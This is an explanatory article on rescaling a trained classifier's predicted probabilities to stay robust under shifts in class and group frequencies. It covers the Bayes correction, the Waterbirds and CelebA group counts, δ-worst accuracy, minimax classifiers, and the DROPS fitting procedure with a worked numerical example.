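# Rescaling a trained classifier's predictions for robustness to changed class and group frequencies

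## Class priors, group priors and how predictions can be rescaled

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for each class and pick the class with the highest. Those probabilities depend partly on the input and partly on how often each class occurred in the training data, so a classifier that saw few examples of a class tends to predict it too rarely where it is more common. One remedy, post-hoc rescaling, leaves the trained model unchanged and multiplies each class's predicted probability by a scaling factor before picking the highest. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method of this kind called DROPS, which fits the factors on a validation set (labelled examples outside the training set) so that accuracy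 holds up over a range of class frequencies. The underlying arithmetic is much older than DROPS and takes only a few lines.

### A bird classifier that relies on the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that shows the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of a standard collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The background is a spurious attribute, meaning a property that goes with the label in training but may not when the classifier is used.

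They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising the average loss over the training examples. Every example has the same weight in that average, so the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, out of 4,795, make up little more than 1% of it. On new images the network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Accuracy on the training images was essentially perfect in every group, including waterbirds on land, so the failure appeared only on new images.

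*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) shows the role of the background more clearly by breaking down the accuracy of a simpler model, which fits a linear classifier to fixed image features. On land backgrounds, the model's accuracy was 97.3% for landbirds and 56.5% for waterbirds.

A class prior is the share of examples that belong to a class (in the example, 23% of the training images show waterbirds). A group is one class combined with one attribute value, and a group prior is the share of examples in that group (1.2% for waterbirds on land). Mean accuracy is the average of the per-class or per-group accuracies, with rare and common ones weighted equally. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

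The "average accuracy" in many published tables weights each test group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use this convention, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still follows it. For ERM on the bird data, Wei and colleagues report 98.1% with training weights, 88.1% with equal weights and about 71% in the worst group. Comparing averages across papers therefore requires checking the weights first.

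### The make-up of Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence on group priors comes from the bird dataset, called Waterbirds, and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or non-blond hair and the spurious attribute is the person's annotated sex. Sagawa and colleagues give the total and the size of the smallest group for each dataset. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives all four training counts for each, and they add up to those totals.

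| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| Non-blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Non-blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 94.3% |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 5.7% |

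The two datasets, though used together, are skewed in different ways. In Waterbirds the background strongly predicts the class, whether it is water or land. Waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with water and under 2% of those with land. In CelebA non-blond people are split almost evenly between the sexes, and only the blond class is heavily skewed. Even among women, only 24% are blond, so a classifier that used sex alone would never predict "blond". The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% in the worst group.

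The test sets differ too. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on each background in the validation and test images. *SAGE* (2026) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. This test set is balanced only within each class, although *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes it as balanced across all combinations of bird and background. Waterbirds are 23.2% of the training images and 22.2% of the test images, so the class priors hardly change between training and test, but the group priors change a great deal.

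In CelebA's official split, the validation and test images are skewed much like the training images. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this is more usual, since people tend to set aside a random part of their data. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced because the dataset was constructed that way, and it still has only 133 waterbirds on land.

Small test groups also make it hard to detect small differences between methods. Sagawa and colleagues estimate that, in their main benchmark, the size of the test group alone gives ERM's worst-group accuracy a standard deviation of 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 points on CelebA. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

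### What has to stay the same

Prior shift is a change in class or group priors between training and use, while the distribution of inputs within each class or group stays the same. For an input x and class y, this means that the class prior p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of species recognition, where a plant looks the same wherever it grows but how often it is seen depends on the place and season. The paper distinguishes prior shift from covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not.

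For groups, the quantity assumed to stay fixed is p(x|y,a), where a is the attribute. This is less demanding than the class assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed. In Waterbirds, when the share of waterbirds over water falls from 95% to 50%, p(x|y) changes because more waterbird photographs have land backgrounds, but photographs of waterbirds over land look the same as before. The class assumption therefore fails, while the group assumption should hold fairly well because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds in the same way throughout.

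### The Bayes correction

Let p stand for probabilities under the training conditions and q for probabilities under the new ones. Bayes' rule gives, for each,

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) · q(x) / q(y)

Under prior shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new class probability gives

q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] · [q(y) / p(y)] · p(y|x)

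The first bracket is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class has the highest probability. We can recover it at the end by making the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of a class is therefore proportional to its old probability times a scaling factor, the ratio of its new prior to its training prior.

Suppose a classifier was trained on data with 90% of one class and 10% of another, and it gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for the common class and 0.3 for the rare one. If the two classes are equally common in use, the rescaling factors are 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and 0.5/0.1, which is 5. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.39 and 1.5, and dividing these products by their sum gives 0.21 and 0.79, so the prediction changes from the common class to the rare one. The image was already evidence for the rare class, because it raised that class's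 probability from 0.1 to 0.3, but the evidence was not strong enough to overcome the nine-to-one imbalance in the training data.

Multiplying a class's probability by q(y)/p(y) is the same as adding log[q(y)/p(y)] to its logarithm. This constant depends on the class but not on the input. In the example, the constants are −0.59 and +1.61. A neural network's final layer produces scores that equal the log-probabilities up to a shift common to all classes, so one can add the constants directly to those scores. With equal target priors, this is the basic form of logit adjustment.

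Two machine learning papers stated the correction early on. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version as a theorem about changed base rates and remarked that it relaxes the near-universal assumption that training and test data come from the same population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the version for any number of classes and already called the formula well known. Their own contribution addressed the case where the new priors are unknown.

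Saerens and colleagues also measured how much the correction improves accuracy when the new priors are known. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the examples. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% at 10% and from 88.5% to 92.0% at 90%. It made no difference at 50%, where the class frequencies matched those in training. The data satisfied the correction's assumption by design, so these results show how well it works when that assumption holds.

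The same derivation works for groups, with one complication. If the attribute is not given at the time of use, the new class probability is a sum over its possible values:

q(y|x) ∝ Σₐ [q(y,a) / p(y,a)] · p(y,a|x)

This formula requires a probability for every combination of class and attribute, but an ordinary bird classifier outputs only class probabilities. The formula reduces to one factor per class when the ratio of new to old prior is the same for every attribute value within a class. The Waterbirds shift is far from meeting this condition, since waterbirds on land become much more common and waterbirds on water become less common.

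### With two classes, rescaling moves a threshold

Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 the probability p and class 0 the probability 1 − p, and the scaling factors are w₁ and w₀. The rescaled score of class 1 is the higher one when w₁p > w₀(1 − p), or equivalently when

p > w₀ / (w₀ + w₁)

Without rescaling, the threshold is 0.5. The factors in the worked example lower it to 0.1, the rare class's training prior. When the target priors are equal, the threshold always equals that prior. Only the ratio of the two factors matters, so Wei and colleagues use a single number in their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

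Rescaling therefore cannot change the order in which a two-class model ranks its inputs. If the model gives some landbird over water a higher waterbird probability than some waterbird over land, every threshold misclassifies at least one of the two images. With more than two classes, all but one of the class factors can be chosen freely, and each pair of classes has its own decision boundary, which still lies at a fixed ratio of the two predicted probabilities.

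Elkan derived the threshold from the costs of errors. If correct decisions have zero cost, predicting class 1 whenever its probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss minimizes expected cost. A bank may therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.1 amounts to treating a missed member of the rare class as nine times as costly as a false alarm. Changing the priors therefore has the same effect on decisions as changing the costs.

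Elkan also recommended training on the original data and computing the decisions afterwards, because rebalancing the training set had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees he examined. His recommendation may not carry over to neural networks, which he did not examine. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, later gave theoretical support for computing decisions afterwards when the goal is to maximize the mean of the two class accuracies. They showed that, under mild conditions, applying a threshold chosen from data to suitable probability estimates is consistent, meaning that with enough data the result approaches the best attainable.

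### Why calibration matters

The Bayes correction treats the model's outputs as probabilities, but they may not be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the images to which it gives a 0.3 probability of a waterbird, 30% show one. A calibrated classifier isn't necessarily useful, since one that predicts the training prior for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

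Neural networks tend to be over-confident, which Sipka and colleagues attribute to over-fitting. Suppose that the right probabilities in the worked example are 0.7 and 0.3 but the network outputs 0.95 and 0.05. Before the correction, this error doesn't affect the decision at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, because the common class has the higher probability either way. But the correction turns the outputs into 0.68 and 0.32 when they should be 0.21 and 0.79, so the common class is still chosen when the rare one should be. A network can therefore appear to classify well on data like its training data even though its probabilities are too inaccurate for the correction to work.

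With only two classes, a decision threshold fitted to data can correct for any distortion of the probabilities that preserves the ranking of examples. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple family of probabilistic models, give probabilities that are too extreme but usually rank examples correctly, and he advised finding the threshold by trial on data instead of by formula. With more classes, fitting scaling factors to data corrects the distortion only partly, because over-confidence stretches the gaps between log-scores and scaling factors can only add constants to them, which does not undo the stretching.

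The training prior in the denominator can be estimated by counting the labels in the training set or by averaging the network's own predictions over it, and the two estimates can differ. Sipka and colleagues compared them for networks trained on a few common and many rare classes, then tested on data with all classes equally common. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy without correction was 25.1%. Dividing by the label counts raised it to 28.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points across five runs, and dividing by the averaged predictions raised it to 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On their versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two other standard image collections, the choice made almost no difference.

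## The case for guarding against a range of priors

The Bayes correction needs the new class priors, which a user often knows only roughly. A hospital may expect about a fifth of its patients to have a certain disease without knowing next winter's figure. Wei and colleagues argue that the usual measures of robustness suit this user badly. Mean accuracy measures performance when all classes are equally common, and worst-class accuracy measures it when every example belongs to the class the model handles worst. Most changes a user has reason to expect lie between these extremes. Some papers also report separate averages for common, middling and rare classes, but the cut-offs (for instance 100 and 20 training examples) are rules of thumb, and the averages give no principled way of moving from one extreme to the other.

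Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, had already made a large part of this case for methods that retrain the model. They give the example of a camera in a car, which sees a changing mix of pedestrians and vehicles as it crosses a city. One model then has to work under many sets of priors, and there may be no sample from each place to estimate them from. The mix matters more when the model's accuracy varies more between classes. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report an error rate of about 24% overall and as high as 80% for some classes. They consider the pure worst case too pessimistic, so they protect against all priors within a certain distance of the training frequencies. Wei and colleagues instead measure the distance from a target prior, which the user can choose.

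### Defining δ-worst accuracy

Let Accᵢ be the model's accuracy on class (or group) i, r the target prior and g any other set of priors. The δ-worst accuracy is

min over g of Σᵢ gᵢ · Accᵢ, subject to D(g, r) ≤ δ

where the gᵢ are non-negative and sum to one, D is a divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) and δ is the radius. One can picture an adversary who sees the accuracies and then picks the least convenient priors inside the radius. At δ = 0 the adversary has no choice, and the result is the accuracy at the target prior, which for a uniform target is the mean accuracy. At a large enough δ the adversary puts all the weight on one class, and the result is the worst-class accuracy.

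Wei and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(g, r) = Σᵢ gᵢ log(gᵢ/rᵢ), with natural logarithms. For two classes and a uniform target, a radius of 0.05 allows the split to move from 50:50 to about 66:34, a radius of 0.1 to about 72:28, and a radius of 0.5 to about 95:5.

With m classes and a uniform target, spreading the weight evenly over k of them gives a divergence of log(m/k). An adversary with radius δ can therefore concentrate on the worst m·e^(−δ) classes. At δ = 1 this is the worst 37%, regardless of the number of classes. The adversary can put all the weight on the single worst class once the radius reaches log m, which is 0.69 for two classes, 1.39 for four and 4.61 for a hundred. A radius of 1 is therefore moderate for a hundred classes, but with two classes it already allows all the weight to fall on the worse one.

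### The minimising weights

An even spread is usually not the adversary's best choice. To find the best one, attach a multiplier λ to the radius constraint and another, μ, to the requirement that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each gᵢ to zero gives

Accᵢ + λ · [log(gᵢ/rᵢ) + 1] + μ = 0

and therefore

gᵢ ∝ rᵢ · exp(−Accᵢ/λ)

Each class's weight is its target weight multiplied by a factor that grows as the class's accuracy falls. A large λ leaves the weights near the target, and a small λ shifts them towards the class with the lowest accuracy. The correct λ makes the divergence equal δ. DROPS uses weights of the same form during fitting, with the average loss on each class in place of its accuracy.

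For four groups with accuracies of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, a uniform target and λ = 0.2, the exponentials are 0.0087, 0.0111, 0.0183 and 0.0639. Dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the middle row below.

| λ | Weights on the four groups | Radius δ | δ-worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.176, 0.195, 0.238, 0.392 | 0.05 | 0.748 |
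| 0.2 | 0.085, 0.109, 0.180, 0.627 | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.016, 0.027, 0.073, 0.884 | 0.92 | 0.584 |
| near zero | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | 0.550 |

Putting half the weight on each of the two worst groups would need a radius of 0.69 and would lower accuracy only to 0.675. The uneven weights reduce it further at half that radius, so interpreting δ = 1 as the "worst 37%" understates what the adversary can do.

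Much of the fall in δ-worst accuracy occurs at small radii. For these radii, it is roughly the accuracy at the target minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the class accuracies, so quadrupling the radius doubles the drop. The figures Wei and colleagues report for ERM follow this closely. On Waterbirds, its δ-worst accuracy is 3.8 points below the mean at δ = 0.05 and 7.6 points below it at δ = 0.2. On CelebA, where the mean is 81.2%, the gaps are 7.4 and 15.2 points. A small radius therefore penalizes uneven accuracy across groups, and even a modest one separates models with similar means.

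### Least favourable priors

Statisticians have long studied this kind of problem as minimax decision-making, which minimises the largest possible loss. With two classes, a fixed classifier's error rate plotted against the share of class 1 is a straight line from its error on class 0 to its error on class 1. The lowest error any classifier could reach forms an arch over the same axis. The arch is zero at both ends, where only one class occurs and a classifier can always predict it. Each optimal classifier's line touches the arch at the prior for which that classifier is optimal.

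The prior at the top of the arch is called the least favourable prior. The tangent there is horizontal, so the Bayes classifier for that prior, called the minimax classifier, makes errors equally often on both classes, and its accuracy does not depend on the priors. If only some priors are possible, the same reasoning applies to the highest point of the arch among them. DROPS searches for such a point within the radius around the target and applies the Bayes correction for that prior.

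The link to rescaling also predates DROPS. In *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) trained neural networks against uncertain priors. They also sketched a variant that would leave the network unchanged and alternate between updating the least favourable prior and rescaling the outputs. They left this variant for future work and warned that it would depend on how accurate the original probabilities were.

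Their main concern was that minimax classifiers can be far too cautious. In one test, a company decides whom to approach with an insurance offer. Approaching a non-buyer costs 1 unit, approaching a buyer earns 17, and approaching nobody costs nothing. The worst possible prior is that there are no buyers, and the minimax classifier is designed for that case. Its largest possible loss was only 0.02 units per person, but when everyone was a buyer, it earned 16.32 units per person less than the ideal, which means it approached only about 4% of them.

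Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between a classifier's loss and that of the best classifier for the same priors. On the insurance data, this reduced the largest regret to 0.92. When every correct decision has the same value, as in plain accuracy, and any prior is possible, minimising the largest regret is equivalent to minimising the largest loss, because the best classifier makes no errors when all cases belong to one class. The two criteria can differ when the priors are confined to a region. Wei and colleagues minimise the largest loss within the radius, which pulls the scaling factors towards priors where every classifier does badly.

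### Can a user choose the radius?

Few users think in units of KL divergence, but a user who can name some plausible priors can compute how far each lies from the target and use the largest distance as the radius. For example, the group shares in the CelebA training set lie 0.34 from equal shares, and those in Waterbirds lie 0.65. A radius of 0.5 around equal shares would therefore cover a return to the training shares in CelebA but not in Waterbirds.

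Other minimax methods compute the size of the region from data. *Minimax risk classifiers* minimise the worst error over all distributions whose feature averages are close to those in the training set. In *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023), the tolerance for each average is its sample standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) notes that the resulting worst-case error bounds the expected error if the distribution that generated the training samples lies in the region. The tolerance measures sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. More training data does not limit how far the priors will move later, so a radius for prior shift has to come from knowledge of the application.

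Wei and colleagues reply that a rough guess is enough. They fitted DROPS on CIFAR-100 with thirteen training radii from 0.1 to 1.3 and evaluated every version at a radius of 1.0, for three levels of class imbalance. Imbalance is the ratio of the most common class's frequency to the rarest's. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the thirteen results, each averaged over five runs.

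| Imbalance ratio | Mean accuracy (%) | 1.0-worst accuracy (%) | Worst-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.6–59.7 | 43.0–45.0 | 20.6–26.5 |
| 50 | 47.4–48.3 | 29.6–31.3 | 8.3–12.9 |
| 100 | 42.5–43.7 | 24.3–26.2 | 6.0–9.4 |

The 1.0-worst accuracy varies by about two points at most. Worst-class accuracy varies more, but its standard deviation across runs is often 2 to 4 points. The smallest radius, 0.1, gave the lowest 1.0-worst and worst-class accuracy at all three levels, so a very small radius seems to give too little protection. Wei and colleagues conclude that a coarse estimate of the radius should be enough, and that values between 0.5 and 1.0 often rank among the best three.

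This answers the worry about choosing a bad radius, but it weakens the argument that the radius gives fine control over robustness, which is the motivation for the method. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 1.3 lets the adversary concentrate on the worst 27% of classes instead of the worst 90%, yet mean accuracy hardly moves and shows no downward trend. If the radius gave fine control, a larger one should add protection and visibly lower mean accuracy. On this dataset, within this range, it acts more like a switch between on and nearly off.

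### Priors that will not occur

A ball around a uniform target allows any class to become more common by the same amount, even one whose frequency the user knows to be stable. It also doesn't account for classes that rise and fall together. Protecting against impossible mixtures lowers accuracy on likely ones.

*Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* (Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, 2021) lets experts set a lower and an upper limit on the frequency of each class. A doctor may not know how common a disease will be but can often say that it will not exceed a certain share of patients. The paper tests this approach on records of 3,658 people from the Framingham heart study, 15% of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. It starts from the training frequencies and widens the limits step by step until they include the least favourable prior. As the limits widened,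 the gap between the two classes' error rates narrowed and the classifier found more of the people who would fall ill, but its worst-case error within the limits also rose. An expert can adjust the limits until the trade-off looks acceptable.

Setting limits on each class's frequency requires two numbers per class, whereas a ball requires only one radius in total. Choosing these limits is easy for two classes but laborious for a hundred. The limits also leave out links between classes. Users of a ball can put part of their knowledge into the target prior. They can also use other divergences, since the definition of δ-worst accuracy allows them.

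Wei and colleagues tested one alternative, reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. The difference matters most when a class disappears. Removing one of a hundred equally common classes gives a divergence of 0.01 under ordinary KL but an infinite one under reverse KL, so the adversary cannot remove any class under reverse KL. They fitted the factors for ordinary KL and evaluated them under both divergences, with an imbalance ratio of 100. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, DROPS remained more accurate than the rival methods across the radii under both divergences. On CIFAR-100, it lost accuracy more slowly than they did as the radius grew. The benefit therefore does not depend on the exact shape of the ball. However, both shapes treat all classes alike, so the test has no bearing on priors that a user could have ruled out.

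### What hedging costs at the target

At the target prior, no classifier can beat the one that is optimal for it. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed within each of two classes, with means two standard deviations apart. The user expects the rarer class to make up 20% of cases and wants protection if its share is anywhere from 10% to 30%. The least favourable prior in this range is 30%, so the minimax threshold is the one that is optimal at 30%.

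| Share of the rarer class | Accuracy, threshold for 20% | Accuracy, threshold for 30% | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.1% | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| 30% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

Hedging gains 0.7 points in the worst case (before rounding), but loses 0.6 points at the target and 1.9 if the class becomes rarer. It also has higher regret, falling 2.8 points short of the best possible at 10%, while the unhedged threshold is never more than one point short.

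A user who wants the highest average accuracy has no reason to hedge against uncertainty that is balanced around the target. Accuracy is linear in the priors, so its average over many possible priors equals its value at their average. In the example, if priors of 10% and 30% are equally likely, the unhedged threshold averages 88.8% accuracy and the hedged one 88.2%, the same as at 20%. The case for δ-worst accuracy therefore has to rest on a special concern for bad outcomes. That concern is reasonable when one model serves many hospitals and each needs a minimum standard, since a good result in one does not make up for a poor result in another. It is also reasonable when the target may be wrong in a direction nobody can predict.

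Guarding against a range of priors may sacrifice little mean accuracy in practice. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off on CIFAR-100, where post-hoc logit adjustment has a slightly higher mean accuracy than DROPS (43.7% against 43.2% at a ratio of 100), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues provide independent evidence for guarding against a range of priors. On eight datasets, they set lower limits on the class priors and compared the largest regret within those limits for three classifiers: one trained for the original priors, one for all possible priors and one for the limited range. The classifier trained for the limited range had the lowest regret, or tied for it, on all eight. On the insurance data, the largest regrets were 2.33, 0.77 and 0.17, respectively. This result is partly due to the test itself, since only the third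 classifier was trained for the range on which all three were judged, but the size of the gap is informative. On a set of Australian credit applications, training for all possible priors instead of the original ones raised the largest regret from 0.03 to 0.64, and training for the limited range did no better than training for the original priors.

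## How the scaling factors are fitted and what is proved about them

The δ-worst accuracy grades a finished classifier. To fit one, Wei and colleagues look for the classifier f that solves

min over f of max over g of Σᵢ gᵢ · ℓᵢ(f), subject to D(g, r) ≤ δ

where ℓᵢ(f) is the average loss on examples of class i. A loss is a penalty that falls as the prediction improves. It takes the place of accuracy because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, which makes it hard to optimise. The search covers every function from inputs to class probabilities, so it includes every network that anyone could train for the purpose. Even so, the solution multiplies the true probability of each class by a single number, and rescaling is enough if the model knows those probabilities.

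### Deriving the optimal scorer

Let ηᵢ(x) be the true probability of class i for input x under the training conditions, and πᵢ the training prior of that class. Hold the priors g fixed for now. By Bayes' rule, averaging over the inputs of class i is the same as averaging over all inputs with weight ηᵢ(x)/πᵢ. With E standing for the average over all inputs,

Σᵢ gᵢ · ℓᵢ(f) = E[ Σᵢ (gᵢ/πᵢ) · ηᵢ(x) · ℓ(i, f(x)) ]

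where ℓ(i, f(x)) is the loss when the true class is i. Since f may take any value at any input, we can minimise the inner sum separately for each x.

The next step needs a proper loss, which is a loss that a forecaster minimizes in expectation by reporting the true class probabilities. If those probabilities are q and the forecaster reports z, the expected loss is Σᵢ qᵢ · ℓ(i, z). The logarithmic loss, −log zᵢ, is proper. For an event with a 30% chance, reporting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.69 and reporting 0.1 gives 0.76. The loss 1 − zᵢ is not proper, because for the same event reporting 0 gives an expected loss of 0.30, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.42.

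At a given x, the numbers (gᵢ/πᵢ) · ηᵢ(x) do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities and leaves the minimiser unchanged. With a proper loss, the best report is therefore

fᵢ(x) ∝ (gᵢ/πᵢ) · ηᵢ(x)

This is the Bayes correction from the training prior π to the prior g.

The adversary, however, does not fix g in advance but chooses it after seeing the classifier. Moving second is normally an advantage, so the min-max value could be higher than the value when the adversary moves first. Sion's minimax theorem, a result from 1958, gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. The weighted loss is linear in g. It is also convex in f if the loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, meaning that the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. The priors within the radius form a closed, bounded and convex set when the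 divergence is convex. Together these facts allow the swap:

min over f of max over g = max over g of min over f

Call this common value V, and let g* be the prior at which even the best classifier has loss V. The robust classifier f* keeps the loss at or below V for every prior in the radius, including g*. No classifier can get below V at g*, so f* must be a best classifier for g*. From the fixed-prior result, it follows that

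fᵢ*(x) ∝ (gᵢ*/πᵢ) · ηᵢ(x)

The most robust classifier is the ordinary Bayes classifier for the least favourable prior within the radius. Wei and colleagues state the theorem for a uniform target, but the same argument holds for any target at the centre.

### What the theorem owes to distillation

Wei and colleagues adapted the proof from *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022). Distillation trains one network, the student, on the class probabilities that another network, the teacher, predicts. Wang and colleagues wanted students with good worst-class accuracy, so they let their adversary choose any priors. Their proof uses Sion's theorem in the same way, and replacing the full set of priors with a ball changes almost nothing because the ball is also convex and closed.

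Wang and colleagues also interpolated between average and worst-class performance. They minimised (1 − α) times the mean class loss plus α times the largest class loss, and showed that the optimal weight on class i is (1 − α)/m + α·λᵢ, where m is the number of classes and the λᵢ are non-negative constants that sum to one. At α = 0.5 with 100 classes, every class therefore keeps at least 0.5% of the weight, whereas a KL ball guarantees no such minimum. DROPS adds a different region of priors to the theory, with a radius and target that the user can set, rather than the idea of interpolating.

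In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues also proved that, if the student can represent the teacher exactly, their procedure produces a student whose training-set predictions are the teacher's probabilities multiplied by one factor per class. They then questioned the need to train a student and tested rescaling the teacher directly as a baseline, which they called post-shifting. Post-shifting searches for the factors that give the highest worst-class accuracy on held-out data.

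On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, post-shifting an ordinarily trained network raised worst-class accuracy from 57.3% to 74.3% and mean accuracy from 76.3% to 78.3%. On imbalanced CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy from zero to only 6.3%, and mean accuracy fell from 43.3% to 27.9%. Wang and colleagues observed that the method often over-fitted the validation set. A free search over a hundred factors to improve one class can easily over-fit, and DROPS restricts the search considerably.

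### The three steps of DROPS

The theorem gives the form of the solution but not the value of g*. To find it, Wei and colleagues replace the radius constraint with a price λ on leaving the target:

L(f, g, λ) = Σᵢ gᵢ · ℓᵢ(f) − λ · [D(g, u) − δ]

where u is the uniform target. DROPS starts from an already trained model, whose predicted probabilities η̂ᵢ(x) stand in for the true ones, and repeats three steps on the validation set.

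1. Update λ by λ ← λ − κ · [δ − D(g, u)], where κ is a step size. If the weights g lie inside the radius, the price falls and they can move further out. If they lie outside, the price rises.
2. Update the weights by gᵢ ∝ uᵢ · exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so classes with a high loss gain weight.
3. Rescale the predictions by fᵢ(x) ∝ (gᵢ/π̂ᵢ) · η̂ᵢ(x), where π̂ᵢ is the estimated prior, and measure the class losses again.

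The weights in step 2 have the same form as the minimising weights for the KL divergence, with losses in place of accuracies. Given the class losses, a single number λ determines all the factors, which leaves far less room for over-fitting than a free search. An implementation has to keep λ above zero, because ℓᵢ/λ is undefined at zero. Wei and colleagues clip λ to a range that begins at zero.

None of this requires running the network again. Wei and colleagues' published code works on saved network outputs, so each round is a pass over a table with one row per validation image and one column per class. The example command runs 25 rounds with a radius of 0.9.

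Step 2 as given above is a simplification. The theory uses an exponentiated-gradient update, which multiplies each weight by the exponential of a step size γ times the slope of L with respect to that weight:

gᵢ ← gᵢ · exp(γ · [ℓᵢ − λ · log(gᵢ/uᵢ) − λ])

followed by division so that the weights sum to one. Collecting the powers of gᵢ gives

gᵢ ∝ (old gᵢ)^(1 − γλ) · [uᵢ · exp(ℓᵢ/λ)]^(γλ)

The new weight is a geometric average of the old weight and the weight the simplified update would give. At γ = 1/λ, the old weight drops out and the two updates are the same. The simplified version is therefore an exponentiated-gradient update with a very large step, but the convergence proof needs a small step that shrinks as the validation set grows.

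### Two rounds worked by hand

This example has three classes, A, B and C, with training shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The target is uniform, the radius is 0.1, the step size κ is 1 and λ starts at 0.6. The loss is the error rate, and the error rates in this example are invented. Before any scaling, the model gets 5% of A, 20% of B and 50% of C wrong.

The weights start at the target, so the divergence is zero and λ falls to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Dividing the error rates by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 1.105, 1.492 and 2.718. Dividing these by their sum, 5.315, gives new weights of 0.208, 0.281 and 0.511. Dividing the weights by the training shares gives scaling factors of 0.35, 0.94 and 5.11. The plain Bayes correction to equal priors would give 0.56, 1.11 and 3.33, so the adversary's weights shift the predictions further towards C.

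Suppose these factors change the errors to 18%, 26% and 20%. The divergence of the current weights is 0.072, still inside the radius, so λ falls again, by 0.028 to 0.472. The last two columns below show the results of the second round.

| Class | Training share | Error before scaling | Weight, round 1 | Factor, round 1 | Error after round 1 | Weight, round 2 | Factor, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
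| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.208 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.310 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.281 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.367 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 5.11 | 0.20 | 0.323 | 3.23 |

Round 1 reduced the error on class C so much that round 2 removed all of C's extra weight and left it slightly below the uniform weight of one third. Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for classes A, B and C. After round 1, the scaled scores are 0.24, 0.19 and 0.51, so the prediction changes from A to C. After round 2, they are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.32, so it changes back to A. The error on C would presumably rise again, and round 3 would give C more weight.

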